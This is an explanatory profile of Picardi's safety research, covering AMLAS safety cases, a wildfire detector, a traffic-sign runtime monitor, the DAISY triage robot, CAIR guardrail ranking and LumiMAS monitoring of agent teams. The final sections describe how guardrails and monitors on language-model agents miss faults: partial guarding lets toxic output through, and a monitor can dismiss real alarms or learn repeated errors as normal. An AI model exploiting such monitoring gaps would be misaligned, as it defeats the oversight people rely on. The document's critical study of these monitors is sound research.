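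The safety case covers two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm that draws crews away from a real one. Three of the system's requirements apply at least partly to the detector. It must find 95% of fires above a set intensity, locate each one to within 6 pixels (180 metres), and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month. A fourth requirement, to alert the emergency services within three hours, depends mostly on how often the satellites pass.

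The limit on false alarms is questionable. It matches the performance of NASA's service, which produces about 52 false alarms a month among some 5,000 detections, but those figures are for the whole United States. The new system could produce that many false alarms in Oregon alone and still meet the limit.

Most of the development data came from South America in 2018. In the first internal test, the detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 image tiles and missed fires in eight of them. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that it found 99.2% of fires, but that figure is the share of all tiles in which it missed no fire. If only some of the tiles contained fire, it missed more than 0.8% of those.

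A team from another organisation then collected the verification images, from places including New Zealand, North Dakota and Tokyo. The detector failed on every urban image, producing many false detections. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that it was unsuitable for cities and that the safety case must include this limitation. They had noted earlier that automatic labelling of the development data could mark intense heat in towns as fire, which may partly explain these failures. The detector failed on only one image outside the cities, where it put the fire in the wrong place for reasons Hawkins and colleagues could not explain.

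This is the clearest case in Picardi's work of the method catching a dangerous fault. The detector had passed the internal tests, but independent pictures exposed the problem before anyone put the detector on a satellite.

In the last test, Hawkins and colleagues ran the detector on real pictures of Oregon, with the target hardware connected to a simulator. They had meant to compare the results with NASA's detections, but the two sets of pictures were taken too far apart in time, so they inspected the output by eye instead. Because some fires were ambiguous, they counted the errors under three standards, for a total of 921 detections.

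| Standard | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The detector missed under 1% of visible fires even by the critical standard, well within its requirement. The false alarms are more worrying. There were 96, nearly double the limit of 52, though Hawkins and colleagues describe this as marginally over. The limit is also for a month, while the counts come from simulated passes over the state, so a month of real passes could produce many more.

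In a later article, *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management*, Hawkins (2023) named the safety requirements and the proof that the data are sufficient as the hardest parts of such a safety case. The detector had not flown when the team published the safety case. The University of York's project page, *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, lists the outcome as a demonstration system tested in a mission simulator.

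### When conditions change after deployment

A safety case describes one model in one setting. Retraining produces a new model, and even a small change in the data can alter its behaviour unpredictably. Repeating all of AMLAS after each update would be slow and expensive.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, published in February 2023 by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, proposed a way to redo only part of a model's safety assurance. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep some layers of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest. The process has three stages. Engineers first develop the model with AMLAS and use the assumptions in its safety case to decide what to monitor. When a monitor detects a change, people judge whether it affects the safety case. They then update the model, the safety case or both, or restrict where the system may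 operate.

One example is a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. The safety case holds only for adults, so a monitor should detect other voices. If the owners retrained the recogniser to understand children, they would have to justify the new recordings and their labels. Under the proposal, they might not need to repeat the work on the adult recordings or the frozen layers.

Keeping the evidence about the old recordings is reasonable, because they haven't changed. Keeping the evidence about the frozen layers is harder to justify. They process a voice exactly as before, but the retrained layers may use their output differently, so the new model could make errors on adult voices that the old one handled correctly. The engineers would still have to rerun the old tests.

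Picardi and colleagues tested none of this, and they acknowledged that they had no strategy yet for assuring part of a model. The 2025 journal paper on AMLAS still lists continuous assurance as future work.

The group built one of the monitors. A car on the road has no correct answers to check against, so it cannot directly detect when its sign reader is wrong. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, including Picardi, trained a second network to estimate from the image how far to trust the sign reader.

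The researchers took 4,110 small pictures of German speed limit signs and a classifier that read 98% of them correctly. They then added five levels of haze and five of blur to the pictures, including zero in each case. Haze mixes each pixel with a fixed colour. With a white haze at strength 0.4, for instance, a pixel of brightness 100 becomes 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 255, or 162. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

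This made 25 versions of the data set, 102,750 pictures in all. The researchers ran the classifier on each version and labelled the whole version by the result:

| Classifier's accuracy | What the car should do | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit its speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop, or hand over to a person | 3 |

The monitor learned to assign pictures to these three groups and chose the right one 92% of the time. Always answering "drive normally" would have scored 60%.

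That 92% doesn't measure the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor catches, because every picture carries the label of its whole version. The monitor therefore learns to recognise bad viewing conditions but cannot learn whether the classifier has misread a particular sign. The "drive normally" group includes conditions in which the classifier misreads up to three signs in ten. The test was probably also too easy, because the researchers shuffled the spoiled pictures before dividing them into training and test data, so the same sign could appear in both with different amounts of haze.

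Vardal and colleagues present the work as an initial experiment. They point out that real fog and rain are less uniform than their artificial haze and blur, and that a car receives a stream of pictures rather than isolated ones. If the thresholds are too strict, frequent false warnings may lead people to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

Researchers have still not settled on a standard way to build such monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft that land by camera, describes a field split among research communities, with each approach covering only some of the risks.

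### Models of the pandemic

Picardi also helped to apply the idea outside machine learning. *Enhancing COVID-19 decision making by creating an assurance case for epidemiological models* (Habli, Alexander and colleagues, September 2020) argued that any simulation used to guide pandemic policy should have an assurance case that sets out the model's assumptions and explains how far its results support a given policy. British health software already had to meet safety standards of this kind, but epidemiological models did not, even though governments relied on them for decisions that affected many lives.

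### Evidence from real use

None of these studies compares accidents or near misses with and without AMLAS. SMIRK and the wildfire detector were tested only in simulators, the pedestrian and speed sign studies used public images, and the work on transfer assurance is a proposal. The results support only the claim that the method helps engineers find missing data, vague requirements and some faults in a model.

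Others outside York have also examined AMLAS. Picardi and colleagues cite a review of its use in healthcare and an evaluation in machine vision, both from 2022. The study of the AI Clinician, the sepsis system, used a clinical hazard to set limits on how the model learned.

The prostate cancer tool comes closest to providing evidence from practice, because clinicians already use it. But Paterson and colleagues give no figures on patient harm before or after the team revisited the hazard analysis, and the need to revisit it shows that the original had missed something.

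Their main lesson from these applications is that safety is a property of the whole system. They complain that people too often ask whether the technology is safe and overlook everything around it. In healthcare, it is rarely clear where one system or service ends and the next begins.

In 2025, Paterson and colleagues were still running case studies meant to provide qualitative findings on whether teams can use AMLAS, whether it produces a clear safety case, and how that safety case fits into the one for the wider system. Finding out whether AMLAS reduces harm would require following deployed systems over time and comparing their failures with those of similar systems developed without it.

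## What else has she worked on, and what are her public views?

Picardi's fullest public account of her views is an undated interview with the University of York. She argues that safe design needs people from several disciplines, as well as the people a system will serve. She says computer scientists can't design a robot for a hospital without clinical knowledge and an understanding of the laws and standards that apply. She would like to involve the wider community more in designing systems used in society, though she says this isn't necessarily easy. People from other fields sometimes don't understand her technical terms, so she has had to learn to explain her work in other words. Picardi says she identifies as disabled and so can understand why different points of view matter.

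She supports the argument with two projects from her time at York: a robot for hospital emergency departments and a study with disabled young people.

### DAISY, a robot for emergency departments

Staff in an emergency department triage walk-in patients by judging how urgently each one needs treatment. DAISY (Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted A&E Triage) is designed to take over part of that work. A robot guides patients through questions on a touchscreen and shows them how to measure their own temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen. The software then suggests possible conditions, tests, simple treatments and referrals, which a doctor can accept, change or discard.

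The University of York's *Could AI and robotics reduce emergency room waiting time?* (2024) names Picardi as lead researcher and co-investigator. Radu Calinescu was the principal investigator, and Ol'Tunde Ashaolu, an emergency consultant, provided clinical knowledge. Picardi said in the article that robotics and AI would be a significant part of healthcare "in one way or another", and that the team was working on how to make them safe, effective and acceptable to patients and medics.

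DAISY doesn't learn its medical judgements from data. It applies rules that a clinician wrote, and Ashaolu, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Emergency Triage Support System*, a paper that Picardi co-wrote, give the one for meningitis as an example. The software suggests meningitis if the patient meets all of these conditions:

- The problem is in the head or neck.
- The patient has a rash, or can't tolerate bright light, or has a headache and is vomiting.
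- At least two measurements are abnormal: a temperature below 36.0°C or above 37.9°C, a pulse above 90, or more than 20 breaths a minute.

A patient with a headache, vomiting, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 95 meets the rule, but the same patient with a pulse of 88 and normal breathing doesn't. A doctor who thinks the second result is dangerous can see which threshold caused it and change the rule. According to the University of York's *DAISY*, the team chose rules for this transparency and could later combine them with other techniques.

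To test the rules, the team's emergency clinician invented 6,237 patients and ran them through the software. The team's medical expert judged 16,995 of the resulting 20,790 assessments (82%) correct. Ashaolu and colleagues attributed the errors to missing rules and to illnesses that appear under more than one name.

Judging by the percentages in the paper, the 6,237 patients seem to be copies of only nine basic patients, each repeated at every age from 18 to 80 and at eleven temperatures (9 × 63 × 11 = 6,237). All of them had a blood oxygen level above 95%, so the test included nobody with the low oxygen that can signal an emergency. The same doctor also seems to have supplied the rules, the patients and the marking, and could have overlooked the same illness in all three.

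Twelve volunteers with a computing background also tried the prototype. They gave it 4 out of 5 for ease of use but 3 for reliability. In July and August 2022, researchers had asked health service staff for their opinions in a study published as *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in Emergency Triage*. The University of York reports that every clinician the project consulted stressed intuition and non-verbal cues, which a touchscreen can't pick up. They liked the idea of DAISY but wanted safeguards.

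Scarborough Hospital began a pilot of DAISY in early 2025. According to York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025), staff would compare DAISY's assessments with a clinician's but treat patients only on the clinician's diagnosis. The study's entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), was last edited in April 2026. It lists the study as complete, with 156 patients instead of the planned 100, but gives no results. Ashaolu led the study, and the entry does not mention Picardi.

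The study's main aim was to find out whether patients accept DAISY, and a secondary aim was to see whether its reports agree with the clinicians' opinions. The study excluded anyone who needed urgent resuscitation or seemed too unwell to take part. That is a sensible precaution in a first trial, but even good results would reveal little about the patients for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

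The entry's plain-English summary also limits the study to "able-bodied" adults, although the formal criteria admit anyone who can use the system alone or with a carer's help. If staff followed the summary, the pilot left out some of the people whose views Picardi most wants designers to hear.

### Designing with disabled young people

"Reimagining Trustworthy Autonomous Systems with Disabled Young People" brought computer scientists and social scientists from York and Sheffield together with nine students aged 12 to 18 at a special school in South Yorkshire. The students had a range of physical and cognitive impairments. They worked as co-researchers, so they helped decide what the project should ask as well as answering questions.

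In the early workshops they discussed who designs autonomous systems, whether people can trust them, and whether designers trust users enough to give them a say. The University of York's *Trustworthy autonomous systems for all?* (2023) describes how the students then designed and built their own robots and other devices around what mattered to them. Colin Paterson, a co-investigator, said the students had questioned the researchers' assumptions and helped them understand how to make such systems more inclusive.

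In *Disabled Young People as Researchers, Designers and Makers*, White, Buxton and colleagues (2025) report findings that are mostly about how to do this kind of research. They recommend starting from the assumption that disabled young people are capable. They also found value in making things together and letting people depend on one another while they work. They acknowledge that the group was mainly White British and call for more diverse research.

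Picardi is not an author of that paper. In her interview, she says the young people on the project pointed out factors the researchers hadn't considered, but she doesn't name any. One of her York group's studies shows how such a factor could matter. The pedestrian videos the group checked in 2020 included no people with disabilities, and a disabled colleague might well have noticed that before anyone trained a detector on the videos. The project didn't test whether involving the students makes a finished system safer.

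### AI risk, regulation and alignment

Searches for talks, posts and interviews found no statement by Picardi on the wider risks of AI, on how governments should regulate it, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The closest match is a University of York notice, *Functional Safety Impacts in Autonomous and Self-Learning Control Systems webinar* (2021), for a talk she was to give on 1 June 2021 about safety processes for machine learning. The notice doesn't describe what she planned to say. Her co-authors have written about regulation, but their writing isn't evidence of her views.

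### Which agent matters most?

At Fujitsu, Picardi works with language models, which AMLAS does not cover. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it. Developers often link several agents into a workflow. One might read a customer's request for a gift, another choose presents, and a third write the reply.

Any of these agents could produce something harmful, so developers add guardrails, which check an agent's output and correct it if necessary. Putting guardrails on every call to a language model can triple the time a workflow takes. In *CAIR* (Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker), Amit Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025) propose identifying the agents that most affect the final answer and guarding only those. Giloni and Picardi contributed equally to the paper.

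The method changes what one agent produces and measures how much the final answer changes:

1. Run the workflow on a sample request and record what each agent produces.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite one agent's output so that it differs as much as possible from the original but is still a valid response to the agent's input.
3. Run the rest of the workflow with the rewritten output and compare the new final answer with the old one.
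4. Do the same for every other agent.

To compare two texts, CAIR converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between the texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The score then comes from four formulas:

- FOC = distance between the old and new final answers
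- AOC = distance between the agent's old and new outputs
- OC = FOC − AF × AOC
- Influence score = α × OC + β × WC

The third formula corrects for the size of the rewrite, since a drastic rewrite is likely to change the final answer more than a mild one. AF is the share of the workflow still to run, including the agent itself, so it is 3/4 for the second of four agents. WC counts changes in which agents run and in what order. The weights α and β are 0.6 and 0.4 in the paper, and developers can raise β for workflows whose agents have more freedom to choose what happens next. If an agent runs more than once, CAIR keeps its highest score.

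Here is how the sums might work out for the gift workflow, with invented distances. The order of the agents is fixed, so WC is 0.

| Agent | AF | AOC | FOC | OC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the request | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Chooses presents | 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Writes the reply | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The agent that chooses presents ranks first. The agent that reads the request would rank second without the correction, because rewriting its output changed the final answer by 0.60. The correction moves it to last place because the rewrite was large and the whole workflow ran after it.

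But the correction doesn't fully remove the effect of the rewrite. The last agent's output is the final answer, so its FOC and AOC are always equal. If the language model had rewritten the reply more drastically, with a distance of 0.60 instead of 0.30, OC would be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and the score 0.24. The agent that writes the reply would then rank first, although nothing about the agent had changed.

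The formula also gives higher scores to agents near the end, because AF shrinks as the workflow goes on. Giloni and colleagues observed that late agents had more influence in fixed chains, and the other methods they tried gave the same result. The pattern therefore isn't just a product of the formula, though CAIR may still exaggerate it.

WC can dominate an agent's score in workflows where the agents choose which agent goes next. As written, the formula adds 0.4 to an agent's score if rewriting its output causes one other agent to drop out, which is more than twice the highest score in the table.

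All this happens before anyone uses the workflow, and it can be slow. A request that triggers J agent runs needs about J(J + 1)/2 runs to analyse. The longest analysis in the study took 24 minutes, for a request that triggered 13 agent runs. Giloni and colleagues estimate that analysing 15 sample requests with 70 runs each would take about a week.

Once the workflow is in use, CAIR compares each new request with the samples and applies the ranking of the closest one, which takes almost no time. The quality of the ranking therefore depends on the samples. Developers have to supply a sample for every function of the workflow, and a request unlike any of them still gets the ranking of the closest one.

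### How well the ranking worked

Giloni and colleagues used a language-model program to build 30 test workflows with 230 functions in total. Ten were fixed chains. In another ten, an orchestrator agent decided at each step which agent to call. The remaining ten had a router, which read the request and sent it down one of three fixed chains.

Nobody knows the true influence of each agent, so the researchers estimated a reference ranking. They collected 150 runs for each function and trained a conventional model to predict the final answer from the difference between each agent's input and output. They used SHAP, a standard tool for explaining predictions, to find which agents most affected the model's predictions. The scores below therefore measure agreement between two estimates.

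The main competing method was eigenvector centrality, which uses only the diagram of connections and ranks an agent highly if it is linked to other well-connected agents. The table shows how often each method agreed with the reference.

| Workflow | Top agent: CAIR | Top agent: centrality | Top two: CAIR | Top two: centrality | Whole ranking: CAIR | Whole ranking: centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
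| Fixed chain | 35% | 48% | 84% | 57% | 24% | 26% |
| Orchestrator | 100% | 100% | 66% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Router | 93% | 0% | 93% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 76% | 49% | 81% | 19% | 29% | 9% |

In fixed chains, the simpler measure, centrality, found the top agent more often than CAIR did. With an orchestrator, both methods were always right, probably because the orchestrator always came first. CAIR's lead in finding the top agent therefore comes entirely from the routers, which account for only 30 of the 230 functions. The averages give each type of workflow equal weight. If every function counted equally, CAIR would find the top agent about 71% of the time and centrality about 64%.

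CAIR has a much clearer advantage in finding the top two agents, which matters more for guardrails because they would normally cover several agents. It still matched the whole reference ranking less than a third of the time. When the two rankings disagreed, human checkers usually preferred CAIR's. This is encouraging for CAIR, but it also casts doubt on the reference used to produce the scores in the table.

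Giloni and colleagues then tried the rankings on nine workflows, putting guardrails on only the top half of the agents. Compared with guarding every agent, this cut the running time by 27.7% and made the guardrails 4.8% less effective at keeping toxic content out of the output. Choosing the agents with the reference ranking saved about the same amount of time but made the guardrails 11.1% less effective.

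The effect differed greatly between workflows, which the averages don't show. Workflows with routers became 40% faster and lost 2.2% in effectiveness, while those with orchestrators became only 18% faster and lost 13.2%. Few developers would accept the orchestrator trade-off where toxic output could do real harm.

Guarding any half of the agents would save time, so the ranking should be judged by how little protection is lost. A comparison with a randomly chosen half would have shown whether the ranking helped, but the experiment didn't include one. A low-ranked agent could also still be dangerous, because CAIR ranks agents by their influence on sample requests that represent the workflow's normal functions. An agent with little influence on those requests could let something harmful through on an unusual one.

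### Watching the whole team

Picardi also co-wrote *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) with ten others, most of them at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The paper describes a three-layer system that watches a team of agents at work and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. LumiMAS follows the work of all the agents together, whereas the York monitor for speed limit signs judged one component from the picture in front of it.

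The logging layer records when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model and every use of a tool. It also records how long the work takes and how much text the models process.

The detection layer uses autoencoders, neural networks trained to compress and then rebuild data. An autoencoder trained on logs of normal work rebuilds similar logs well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests a fault. One autoencoder processes measurements such as time and tool use, another the meaning of what the agents write, and a third combines the two. For example, an agent stuck repeating a step would take unusually long, while one that had strayed from its task might finish on time but write about the wrong thing.

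In the explanation layer, one language-model agent classifies the fault or dismisses the alarm as harmless. Another traces the fault to the agent that introduced it. These agents run only after an alarm, which keeps routine monitoring fast. But the dismissals need checking too, because wrongly dismissing an alarm would hide a real fault.

Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on seven applications built with two common software platforms. They designed two of the applications to show how a made-up fact or a bias affects the rest of the team. They report that LumiMAS was effective at detecting faults, classifying them and finding their source. They presented the work in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

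LumiMAS isn't mainly designed to detect when agents fail to check whether a task is complete or correct. It may detect such a failure if the work takes an unusual amount of time or text, but it doesn't compare the result with a correct answer. The approach also depends on the training logs showing good work. If a team of agents made the same mistake throughout those logs, the autoencoders would learn to treat it as normal.

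Picardi's other papers from 2026 are about the security of language-model agents.
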